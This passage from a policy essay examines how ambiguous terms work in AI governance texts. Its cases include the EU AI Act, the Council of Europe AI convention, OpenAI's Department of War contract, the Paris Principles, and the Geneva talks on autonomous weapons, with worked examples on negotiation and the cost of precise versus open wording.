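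The exemption's sentences also fit together badly. The exemption depends on the absence of significant risk, yet it applies "where any of the following conditions is fulfilled". A tool that sorts emergency calls into queues might perform only a narrow procedural task and still be dangerous. It could be read as exempt because it meets a condition, or as high-risk because it fails the general test. The general test resembles the Parliament's text, while the conditions develop the Council's idea of accessory output, so the problem may have arisen when negotiators joined two drafts under pressure. They may equally have noticed it and left it unresolved.

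The exemption is therefore deliberately ambiguous. The legislators knew they were giving up a clear rule, and they left the first judgment to companies. We cannot tell from the public drafts whether the unclear relationship between the general test and the four conditions is also deliberate.

### "Systemic risk" and general-purpose models

None of the three opening texts had a class of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It emerged from the trilogue, so the drafts are less helpful here, though they still show what the two sides wanted. The Parliament had asked for demanding duties on the models behind generative AI in general. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy argued instead for codes of conduct that developers would write for themselves. The final Act puts light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones, including model evaluations, adversarial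 testing and incident reports, on those with systemic risk. Supporters of strict rules could say that binding safety duties had survived, while the three governments could say that most European developers would never be subject to them.

That bargain was about how many models to cover, and the legislators expressed it as a number. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. Its definition of systemic risk is far looser. It covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".

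The looseness of "systemic risk" in the AI Act may have been strategic, because it could help a coalition form. The EU's 2022 law on online platforms already used "systemic risks" for harms such as damage to elections, while *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* (Khutsishvili, 2025) connects the AI Act's usage with AI safety researchers' fears of uncontrollable systems and cascading failures. A politician worried about disinformation and a researcher worried about loss of control could both support a rule on "systemic risk" without agreeing about which danger it was for. However, the definition is wide enough to include both dangers, so neither had to misread it. There is also no known exchange in which one institution insisted on one meaning and another rejected it, as India and Israel did over Resolution 242.

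There is better evidence for scientific uncertainty. In the Act's recitals, which explain the law's purpose, the legislators describe training computation as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". They add that people may understand a model's full range of abilities only after it is on the market. Recitals matter because the EU's highest court interprets binding articles in the light of their declared purpose, as Kaminski and Selbst explain. The legislators also allowed the Commission to change the threshold. Even a negotiator who fully agreed with the Parliament would have faced the same difficulty in 2023, because nobody had a test that could sort models by the harm they might do to a whole society.

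Criticism of the term provides further evidence. Smuha calls the threshold rather arbitrary because many models below it can also pose systemic risks and the industry is learning to build smaller models that do more. Khutsishvili objects that the Act assumes a causal link between a model's capabilities and systemic risk without demonstrating it, and treats a contested idea as settled. Both objections concern missing knowledge. Khutsishvili's objection is also a warning that legislators can present uncertainty as if it were precision, which is nearly the opposite of strategic ambiguity. That warning is fair when applied to the definition, which only a new law can change, but slightly unfair when applied to the threshold, since the Commission can revise it.

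Drafters had to leave "systemic risk" open because they didn't know enough to define it precisely, but the decision to limit the heavier duties to a small class of models was an ordinary political bargain.

### The Council of Europe's clause on private companies

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024 and is also open to states outside Europe. During the talks, the United States, a non-member, pressed for a treaty covering public authorities, while the EU wanted it to cover private companies as well.

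Article 3 applies the whole convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state must "address risks and impacts" in line with the convention's object and purpose. It can do so by applying the convention's principles and obligations to private actors or by "taking other appropriate measures", and it must formally declare which it has chosen.

This is a rare case where the text itself shows intent. It sets out two alternatives and a procedure for choosing between them, which nobody would draft by mistake, and no scientific discovery could have settled whether to regulate companies by treaty. The drafting is therefore **deliberate**. The strategic ambiguity lies in the word "appropriate" rather than in the choice of method, since every signatory knows that two methods are available and can look up what the others have declared. A government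 that favors voluntary industry standards and one that favors licensing can each regard its own measures as appropriate. A state's declaration shows which method it has picked, but not necessarily how much it will require of its companies.

### OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of War

The fourth case has the least complete record, although the parties talked about it constantly. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include "any lawful use" language in its contracts for AI services within 180 days. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, explains that this meant removing any supplier restriction that went beyond the law.

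Anthropic, which already supplied the military, refused. It wanted two explicit exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained that current law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, so a promise to act lawfully would not exclude such surveillance. Earlier that day, the department's spokesperson, Sean Parnell, had denied that it had any interest in mass surveillance of Americans. He asked only for use "for all lawful purposes", according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. The talks failed, and Hegseth moved to blacklist Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. A federal judge ruled that step unlawful in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks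 Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of the Department of War's deadline for Anthropic. It published some of the wording the next day and an addition on 2 March, both in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The same page lists three "red lines" that the company wanted to protect, which differ from the contract wording.

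| Subject | OpenAI's red line | Wording published on 28 February | Wording added on 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No use for mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, "as consistent with these authorities" (a list of laws and directives) | No intentional use for domestic surveillance of US persons, including through purchased data |
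| Weapons | No use to direct autonomous weapons systems | No use to "independently direct" such weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control" | None |
| High-stakes decisions | No use for high-stakes automated decisions | No use to take over decisions for which the same authorities require human approval | None |

The published clause first allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", the phrase Parnell had demanded. Each limit then refers to a law or policy. The red line on weapons has no exceptions, but the clause's limit on weapons applies only where a rule already requires human control, and some of those rules are the department's own.

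OpenAI told readers that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. Its national security lead likewise said the company had intended lawful use to mean lawful "at the time the contract is signed". *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes this remark and disputes it, arguing that contract law doesn't usually work that way. The published excerpts support OpenAI only partly at best. They cite the department's directive on autonomous weapons with its date, 25 January 2023, which could tie the contract to that version, but they name the surveillance laws without any wording that would exclude later changes. OpenAI also relied on protections outside these clauses. It would provide the models only through the cloud, with its own safety filters and with cleared staff involved, and it was "confident"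 that neither mass surveillance nor autonomous weapons could result.

The contract's first version protected "private information", which would have left location and browsing records from data brokers available, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). After several days of public criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, to rework the contract. The first added sentence opens with a reference to applicable laws and forbids anyone to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the department "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, expressly including the use of "commercially acquired" personal information. The parties had not formally signed the new text when Axios published it on 3 March.

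According to OpenAI, the department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service. The two sentences of new wording do not include this exclusion. Descriptions of what would lift it also differ. Altman wrote on X of a "follow-on modification" to the contract, while the company's web page refers to "a new agreement".

Some evidence suggests that the parties left the wording open through haste rather than on purpose. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI began negotiating on a Wednesday and signed that Friday. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a memo to staff in which Altman regretted the rush and wrote that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The admission deserves some weight because it embarrassed him, but it was mainly about timing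 and appearances, and it doesn't establish that any particular word was a mistake.

The department probably knew about the gap over purchased data, although the parties closed it within days of the complaints, which suggests an accident. thezvi, who relies partly on private sources, reports that the department's negotiators had insisted to Anthropic on analysing large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans, and they signed the contract with OpenAI that same week. OpenAI may have overlooked the gap. Asked on X whether the contract would let the Pentagon acquire or analyse commercial data at scale, Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security work, replied that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do so. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) shows that this was wrong, citing a declassified intelligence report on such purchases.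 If Mulligan believed it, OpenAI thought that "lawful" already excluded a practice the department considered lawful.

The parties added the word "intentionally" while fixing the contract, so it is harder to explain as an oversight. Intelligence agencies distinguish deliberate surveillance of Americans from "incidental" collection, in which they gather Americans' data while pursuing foreign targets. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that the qualifier was a "get out of jail free card". Tillipman warns that, without a definition of domestic surveillance, compliance may depend on how the department describes a task rather than on what the system produces.

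Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, wrote the argument that an "evil" department lawyer might make, which thezvi reproduces. The lawyer would argue that "surveillance" has a technical meaning in the foreign-intelligence statute that the clause cites, and that analysing purchased records falls outside it. The lawyer would add that "tracking" and "monitoring" suggest something persistent, so a single search for everyone who visited a certain mosque would not count as either. Carson, who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, conceded that the new wording was an improvement if the department applied it in good faith. His argument shows that the text can be read permissively, but it is not evidence that anyone in the department read it that way when the parties agreed on the wording.

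The parties' public statements don't settle the matter either. OpenAI presented the added sentences as making its principles "as clear as possible". A Pentagon official told Axios that they proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". These remarks support opposite accounts of who gave way, yet both sides claim to oppose mass surveillance. The test of whether they read the clause differently would be how each applies it to a hard case, such as a search of purchased location data that happens to include Americans, but neither has done this publicly.

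The failed talks with Anthropic show what happens when a party examines an open term closely. According to thezvi, Michael wanted a clause saying the department would keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers saw a loophole, because the department could decide that an override was not appropriate. That account isn't based on a published draft. If it is accurate, the phrase could not produce agreement because Anthropic understood the other reading and would not accept it.

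In September, after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, the government gave reporters a version of an earlier OpenAI contract that described models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely decline a military request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said that it was not the final version. OpenAI says the department proposed the phrase and removed it when the company objected. A separate paper, which both sides signed on 6 February, shows that OpenAI accepted some version with the same number.

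If OpenAI is right, a precise option was proposed and dropped, and the parties knew weeks before the February deal that they disagreed about how often a model should refuse. The section of the 27 February contract with the same heading might show what replaced the phrase, but it is blacked out. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that a whole section headed "System Oversight" is also blacked out. OpenAI's spokesperson told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects the red lines, but stated them without the conditions in the published clauses.

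Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, offered The Intercept two explanations in March. OpenAI might know that its red lines are "fake" and have written the contract for publicity, or it might understand the contract differently from the government. The ambiguity would be deliberate and aimed at the public in the first case, and accidental, at least on OpenAI's side, in the second. Mulligan's mistake about purchased data fits the second explanation, but experienced national-security lawyers added "intentionally", which fits the first somewhat better. A third possibility is that both sides knew they read the contract differently and relied on the safety filters to prevent a confrontation.

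The agreement's reliance on existing law was plainly deliberate. The department demanded a contract built on lawful use, and OpenAI accepted limits that refer to existing law, whereas Anthropic had insisted on separate prohibitions. We cannot tell from the published evidence whether the two parties knowingly read those limits differently. The drafts exchanged between that Wednesday and Friday would probably settle the question. The blacked-out oversight section might also settle it, if it states who has the final say when OpenAI's filters block a use that the department considers lawful.

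## Deciding whether to leave a term open in a negotiation

According to the blogger, Anthropic's lawyers rejected "as appropriate" because they could see how the Department of War might use it. A negotiator offered an open term can reject it, accept it, or propose something narrower. The usual argument for accepting is that people can work together without agreeing on everything. The best-known version of this argument comes from legal theory.

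### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), describes how people in legal disputes often agree on a result and a narrow explanation for it while disagreeing about fundamental principles. If they get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. One legislator might fear that AI will discriminate against job applicants and another that it will help terrorists, yet both could vote to make developers report serious incidents within 72 hours without agreeing on which danger is worse. Sunstein considers such agreements an important source of social stability and a way for people who differ deeply to show one another respect.

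In an incompletely theorized agreement, as Sunstein describes it, the parties settle the particulars without agreeing on the theory behind them. The 72-hour deadline is a good example, and it is unambiguous. Companies that promise "appropriate safeguards" settle the general aim but leave the particulars open. A negotiator might cite Sunstein's idea to defend such vague wording, but the idea is closer to an argument for specific terms.

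Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy, where researchers who work on present harms, such as biased algorithms, are divided from those who worry about far more capable future systems. Stix and Maas feared that policymakers would treat a divided field as a set of competing interest groups. They pointed to a better model in the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s, who kept a high level of consensus on concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 arms control treaty. Their example of failure was nanotechnology, where a public quarrel between two leading figures in 2003 left a caricature of the field. These few cases were chosen to illustrate a point, so they show that unity can help but not how often it does.

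Stix and Maas think an incompletely theorized agreement is suitable when the underlying disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. Their candidates include limits on military AI, action against AI-made disinformation, and norms for publishing research that others could misuse. One group may worry about criminals using today's language models and the other about the open release of much more advanced systems, but both could support the same precautions on publication.

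Stix and Maas concede that an agreement of this kind can be brittle, because nobody has explored its boundaries and a new question may suddenly reveal a disagreement. They also concede that it is a stopgap, and that if the two groups settle early on one policy, they may cut off the conversation that would have led both to prefer another. Finally, they admit they are assuming AI policy is urgent, which others could dispute.

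The last limit they identify, and the most important for drafting, is that a sloppy agreement may settle on a vague principle, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", instead of a policy, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. They call this a "worst-of-both-worlds" outcome because the parties stop debating their principles without getting a concrete policy. They recommend tying every such agreement to actions that somebody can carry out. On that advice, a negotiator should turn down many of the open terms in current AI pledges, or at least ask what each signatory will do differently after signing.

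### A threshold that no number can satisfy

When the parties disagree about the particulars themselves, moving to a lower level of abstraction doesn't help, but an open term can still get their signatures. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard explanation, which is that drafters are more willing to enact a text with several possible meanings because each can anchor on the one they prefer.

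Suppose a government and several developers are negotiating a pledge to withhold any model that scores above a threshold on a 0-to-100 test of dangerous abilities. A lower threshold is stricter. The government will accept a threshold of at most 40, and the developers will accept one of at least 60, so at least one side would reject any number.

Someone then suggests a pledge that developers will withhold any model with a "dangerously high" score, with a panel to decide later what this means. A expects the panel to choose 35, and B expects it to choose 65. If each point on the scale is worth one unit to each side, A's gain from a threshold *T* is 40 − *T*, and B's is *T* − 60. Each side expects to gain 5 units over having no pledge, so both sign.

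| The panel's reading | Result for A | Result for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | +5 | −25 | −20 |
| 50 | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| 65 | −25 | +5 | −20 |

The total is the same in every row because (40 − *T*) + (*T* − 60) = −20 for any *T*. The two sides' combined expected gain of 10 units came entirely from the 30-point difference between their forecasts. Both would sign only if A expected 40 or less and B expected 60 or more, so their forecasts had to differ by at least 20 points and could not both be right. Whatever the panel decides, at least one side will regret signing, and both will if the panel splits the difference.

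Now suppose both sides think the panel is equally likely to choose 30 or 70, which averages 50. A would gain 10 units or lose 30, an average loss of 10, which is exactly what A would lose if the pledge simply said 50. B's average loss is also 10. The averages match the payoffs at 50 because the payoffs are linear. For A, the expected value of 40 − *T* equals 40 minus the expected value of *T*. With shared forecasts and linear payoffs, an open term is worth no more to either side than a fixed number equal to its expected value. A side that dislikes risk would do better with the fixed number.

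An open term therefore needs some other justification, and the best one is that the panel will know more later. Suppose research due next year will show that the right threshold is either 30 or 70, with equal odds, and that each side loses one unit for every point of error. Payoffs are no longer linear, since a threshold can now be wrong in either direction. A threshold of 50 written today is certain to be 20 points off. An open term does better if the panel will read the research and choose a threshold that is, on average, less than 20 points off. But if the parties can already describe the possible findings, they could write into the agreement which finding sets the threshold at 30 and which sets it at 70, and would not have to trust the panel to choose.

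Another possible justification is that conceding openly would be politically damaging. Perhaps A could accept a number as high as 55 and B one as low as 45, but A's minister has publicly promised never to go above 40, and B's members would revolt at anything below 60. If both expect the panel to choose 50, each gains 5 units, and this time the gain is real. Negotiators can then blame the panel for a compromise they had privately accepted. But the voters and members who believed the public positions don't know what was agreed, so leaving the term open for this reason is harder to defend than leaving it open to wait for research, even though the bargain is more stable than one based on incompatible forecasts.

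To find out which kind of bargain they have, negotiators can write down a few hard cases and ask each side to predict how the panel would decide them. He and colleagues ran a similar test on a large scale, using the written principles that developers use to train AI models. They measured how consistently a panel of language models judged whether each rule had been followed in 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations. Rewriting the ambiguous rules made the judgments significantly more consistent, and so did telling the models which method of interpretation to use. A negotiating team could test a draft clause this way at little cost, although agreement among language models would not prove that a court would agree with them.

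Comparing predictions with the other side may destroy the deal. A negotiator who wants to avoid that can still make the predictions privately and ask whether their own side could accept the answers it likes least.

### Paying to define a term now or later

Precise terms also take time and money to draft. Kaplow argued that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so precision is more likely to be worth the expense when people will apply the text often.

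Suppose setting an exact test score in the pledge would cost €2 million in studies and meetings, and each later dispute would cost €20,000 because someone only has to look up the number. Writing "dangerously high" instead would cost €200,000, but each dispute would cost €110,000 because it would need experts and lawyers.

| Number of disputes | Total cost with a fixed score | Total cost with "dangerously high" |
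|---|---|---|
| 5 | €2.1 million | €0.75 million |
| 20 | €2.4 million | €2.4 million |
| 50 | €3.0 million | €5.7 million |

The fixed score costs €1.8 million more to write and saves €90,000 on each dispute, so it pays for itself after 20 disputes. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so disputes will probably be rare, which favours the standard.

People also pay for advice before they act, as well as for disputes. If 30 companies each paid an extra €40,000 a year for legal advice about "dangerously high", the total would be €1.2 million a year. The fixed score would then be cheaper after eighteen months, even if nobody went to court.

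Frequent revision favors the standard. If the test score needed six revisions, as the US export threshold for computers did, and each cost €1 million, the rule would cost €9 million with 50 disputes, compared with €5.7 million for the standard (excluding legal advice).

Precedent can also make a standard cheaper. If the first five decisions settled what "dangerously high" means and each later dispute cost only €20,000, the total for 50 disputes would fall to €1.65 million, less than the fixed score would cost even without revisions. The panel would in effect have written the rule gradually, but this works only if it publishes its decisions and follows them. When a company interprets its own promise in private, later readers can't learn from that interpretation and have to work out the meaning again.

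When a market has a few large companies, they may also influence what the standard turns out to be. In a 2014 economic analysis with applications to financial regulation, Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser concluded that companies that are large relative to their market will act strategically to shape a standard that officials have not yet fixed, which they cannot do with a rule already in place. If the leading AI developers all used the same weak filter, a later panel might well regard it as normal and therefore "appropriate".

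Kaplow's comparison concerns what is best for society as a whole, but negotiators usually don't pay all the costs. In the example, they save €1.8 million by leaving the term open, while the later costs fall on regulators, courts and companies that may not have taken part in the negotiation. They may therefore choose the open term even when it costs more overall. None of these figures includes the harm a model could cause before anyone settles what the term means.

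### What governments did with "shall" and "may"

It is hard to measure whether open wording changes later behaviour, because negotiators tend to save it for the provisions that are hardest to carry out. If governments then ignore those provisions, either the wording or the difficulty could be the reason. In *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, Linos and Pegram (2016) found a text that largely avoids this problem.

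The Paris Principles are non-binding UN standards for national human rights institutions, the independent agencies that states set up to protect people's rights. They came out of a three-day workshop in 1991, attended by fifty people from 35 countries. Many governments stayed away because they expected nothing important to happen. Four representatives of existing institutions, from Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, wrote a draft behind the scenes, and the meeting adopted it on the last day without debate. The UN General Assembly endorsed it unchanged in 1993, so governments had almost no chance to soften the parts they disliked.

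The drafters used "shall" for some safeguards and "may" for others, often for no good reason. For example, they knew little about Latin America's human rights ombudsmen ("We didn't have Google", a person close to the talks recalled), so features typical of those offices tended to get a "may" or no mention.

Linos and Pegram recorded which of 22 safeguards each of 107 countries gave its institution at its founding. The Principles recommend eight of these safeguards firmly and nine flexibly, and omit five. A second scholar who sorted the safeguards independently put 21 of the 22 in the same categories. Linos and Pegram also looked for signs that the drafters had reserved "shall" for the easy safeguards, and found none. Institutions founded before the workshop had, on average, 63 percent of the firm safeguards and 64 percent of the flexible ones. Experts later rated the two groups as almost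 equally difficult to implement and the firm safeguards as slightly more important.

For institutions founded after the workshop, the estimated probability that a country adopted a safeguard was 0.55 if the Principles omitted it and 0.74 if they firmly recommended it. Flexible wording made no detectable difference compared with omission. The gap between firm wording and omission was largest in authoritarian states, where the probability rose from 0.42 to 0.81. In democracies it rose from 0.60 to 0.73.

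Linos and Pegram also compared institutions founded before and after the workshop:

| Probability that an institution has the safeguard | Founded before | Founded after |
|---|---|---|
| Firm wording, democracies | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Firm wording, authoritarian states | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Flexible wording, democracies | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Flexible wording, authoritarian states | 0.64 | 0.44 |

They suggest that authoritarian governments wanted credit for having an institution but feared a powerful one, so they focused on the items that critics could easily check. The drop from 0.64 to 0.44 is large, but it compares different countries at different times, and safeguards that the Principles never mentioned also seem to have become rarer in authoritarian states. The safer conclusion is that "may" did no better than not mentioning a safeguard, and it is less certain that "may" did harm.

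Politicians in Chile, a democracy, also used the loose wording. Linos and Pegram write in their summary for the political science site Good Authority that Chile created an institution that cannot hear individual complaints. Under the Principles, institutions only "may be authorized" to hear them, and the minister who introduced the bill argued that this made the power "not indispensable". Leaving the power optional was unfortunate, since Linos and Pegram (2017), in *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?*, found complaint-handling particularly useful because it helps institutions build a broad base of support.

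This is the best evidence available on the drawbacks of open wording, but it applies only partly to AI. The study examined what founding charters contained, whereas many AI commitments concern what companies do every day. It also relied mainly on the difference between "shall" and "may", so its results apply more directly to discretionary language than to an open term such as "adequate" in a sentence that begins with "will". Finally, it covered governments rather than companies, although a company that wants credit for safety and finds some safeguards expensive has a similar incentive to concentrate on whatever outsiders can check. If AI companies behave as those governments did, the December steps under the Joint Commitment should produce auditors on time, but the board meeting, which the companies only "aim to hold", is more likely to be delayed.

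The study cannot measure what flexible wording gains, because in 1991 there was hardly any bargaining. The 2015 Paris climate agreement shows the gain more clearly. Its final draft said that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide emissions targets. American officials objected, since a binding target might have needed the consent of a hostile Senate, and the organisers changed the word to "should" hours before the conference adopted the text. The change may have kept the United States in the agreement. Linos and Pegram worried more about the agreement's provisions on adapting to climate change, where states promise to make plans "as appropriate". In 2016 they warned that governments might neglect adaptation in favour of duties with firmer wording.

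### One sentence on extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

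Two months earlier, in March, another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had published a more specific text. Its open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Bengio signed it, but the three company heads did not. The comparison is imperfect because the statement didn't mention a pause at all. It shows that the three executives would endorse the concern without a pause, but they might have accepted a different remedy.

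The statement leaves the term "priority" open. Someone who wanted an international treaty to halt the largest training runs could sign it, and so could someone who planned to train larger models with a bigger safety team. By Stix and Maas's standard, this is the wrong kind of agreement because it is entirely abstract and doesn't require anyone to do anything.

But the organisers mainly wanted to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously. Each signature did that as soon as it was published, without anyone having to interpret "priority" later. Leaving the term open therefore did very little harm, and would do serious harm only if someone treated the list of names as support for a particular policy, because the signatories never agreed on one.

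### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments faced a harder version of the problem in Geneva in November 2026. The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties were discussing what to do about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Nearly 100 countries backed negotiations on a binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Seven of the keenest, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish a binding treaty within a year.

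The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. Russia objected, and an all-night session failed to change its position. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) also lists the United States among the reluctant countries. Just before five in the morning on 21 November, the conference settled for a weaker mandate. States now have two years "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on these weapons, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relies on the Guardian's reporting.

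The open term is "instrument", which can mean a treaty or a political declaration with no legal force. Journalists described the result differently, with "collapse" in one headline and "agreement" in another. The conference's chair, Julien Thöni, announced that the parties had agreed to start drafting. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, emphasised that they had made no firm commitment to rein in the weapons. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the UN had postponed the rules.

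The open wording almost certainly made agreement possible, because a precise proposal with majority support failed in the same room that week. But this bargain differs from the one over the test score because the parties themselves, rather than an outside panel, will decide whether the instrument is binding. They will again decide by consensus, so no state risks an obligation it rejects. They also didn't need incompatible forecasts to agree. Russia and Austria could both have expected a non-binding text in 2028 and still have preferred two years of drafting to a conference that ended without agreement.

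The same veto limits what supporters of a ban gained. In 2028 they will face the same deadlock as in 2026 unless some government changes its mind. That might happen because of battlefield experience, a change of leadership, or a draft less threatening than the military powers feared. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports a diplomat's complaint that those powers had managed to impose many obstacles.

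Whether the mandate was worth accepting also depends on what its supporters could have done instead. Governments that wanted to ban landmines gave up on consensus and negotiated their own treaty, which they signed in 1997. Others did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties contain clear prohibitions, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Supporters therefore have to choose between a precise text without the main military powers and an open one with them. The mandate does not stop supporters from starting separate talks, but reluctant governments can now reply that talks are already under way.

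The drafters will also have to deal with "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013 and that many governments have since adopted. The idea is that a human being must have real influence over each use of force. A soldier who presses a button whenever a screen lights up, with no information about the target, has control in name only, and the word "meaningful" is there to exclude this. Beyond that, people read the phrase in at least three ways:

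- A person approves each target before the weapon strikes.
- The weapon chooses targets itself, while a person watches and can call off an attack.
- A commander decides where, when and against what kind of target to use the weapon, which then works alone.

Suppose an army launches a drone that circles for six hours over a battlefield where the enemy is jamming radio signals. The drone attacks any air-defence radar it detects. Nobody can approve its targets or call it back, so it fails if "meaningful human control" requires either. It may pass if the term only requires a person to set limits beforehand, because an officer chose the area, the duration and the type of target. A government that owns such drones and one that wants to ban them can therefore both support meaningful human control, just as two sides can both support withholding models with "dangerously high" scores.

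The United States has preferred its own phrase. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This leaves at least as much open, so swapping one adjective for the other would probably achieve little.

Sunstein's advice to move to particulars looks more promising. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended human supervision and limits on the types of target, how long and over how large an area a weapon may operate, and the situations in which armies may use it. Two governments could agree, without settling what makes control meaningful, that no weapon should search for targets on its own for more than an hour or anywhere near civilians. They would disagree about the numbers, but could at least see how far apart they were.

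### When openness is worth its price

Before accepting an open term, a negotiator should propose a precise one and see who refuses it. The supporters of a ban did this in Geneva, so they know what they gave up in their compromise and which governments they did it for. The drafters of many company pledges seem not to have tried this, and may have given up precision for flexibility that no signatory needed. The negotiators of the EU's AI Act at least started from a clear list before they replaced it with a standard.

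If the precise version fails, the next question is how the parties expect the term to be read. Leaving it open is reasonably safe when they expect the same reading, or when each could accept the reading it likes least. If each side signs because it privately expects to win a later argument over the term's meaning, they have only postponed the conflict, and the loser may feel cheated.

If negotiators leave a term open, they should also have a way to settle it later. There should be research under way, a date for reviewing the results, and a person or body with the authority to decide. The phrase "as evaluation science matures" indicates at most that research is under way. Someone should also publish the decisions, since otherwise settling disputes will not make the term any clearer.

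The harm that could happen before a term's meaning is settled matters more than the effort of drafting. Readers can argue for years about whether a company's transparency report is "sufficiently detailed" without anyone getting hurt. A dispute about whether a model is too dangerous to release is different, because a company cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it. In such cases an interim rule, even a crude one, is usually better than an open term alone.

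The most important duty should have the firmest verb. The Paris Principles suggest that an optional duty may achieve no more than an omitted one, so a negotiator who changes "will" to "may" gives away nearly everything. Keeping "will" and leaving an adjective open gives away much less.

The invented pledge on biological weapons could pass most of these tests with small changes. Companies would promise to test each model, send the results to an outside panel, and wait to release the model until the panel publishes its answer on whether their safeguards are "appropriate". The government could still hope that the panel will tell companies to withhold dangerous models, while the companies could still hope that it will accept a filter. A party that rejects even this version was probably counting on nobody ever deciding whether the safeguards are appropriate.

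## Choosing who will settle the meaning later under the EU AI Act

An open term gives power to whoever interprets it. If the companies in the invented pledge could choose the members of the outside panel, they would largely control what "appropriate" meant, whatever the government had hoped when it signed. The EU's AI Act contains many such terms, and private committees, officials, companies and courts each have some of the power to interpret them.

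Article 15, for example, requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". A company that wants to sell a phone app for spotting skin cancer has to find out what that means, and five kinds of interpreter could give it an answer.

| Interpreter | What it can settle | Legal effect of its answer | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
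| European standards bodies | How to meet the technical requirements for high-risk systems | The law presumes that products following the standard comply ("presumption of conformity"), once the Commission cites it | One standard published, the rest in development |
| European Commission, through guidelines | How officials read the Act | Not binding, but influential | Draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk |
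| Drafters of the code of practice | How developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties | Voluntary, with no presumption of conformity | In use since August 2025 |
| Providers | Whether their own system is high-risk and, usually, whether it complies | Stands unless an authority objects | Main duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Courts | Any term in the Act | Binding | Waiting for the high-risk duties to apply |

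### The standards committee

Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk AI. Their members are national standards bodies, and their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) does the work.

It is hard to find out who sits on the committee. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that big technology companies dominate it and that nobody publishes which interests its members represent. The European Commission admitted in its February 2026 reply that it had no official statistics, but cited a questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's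 experts.

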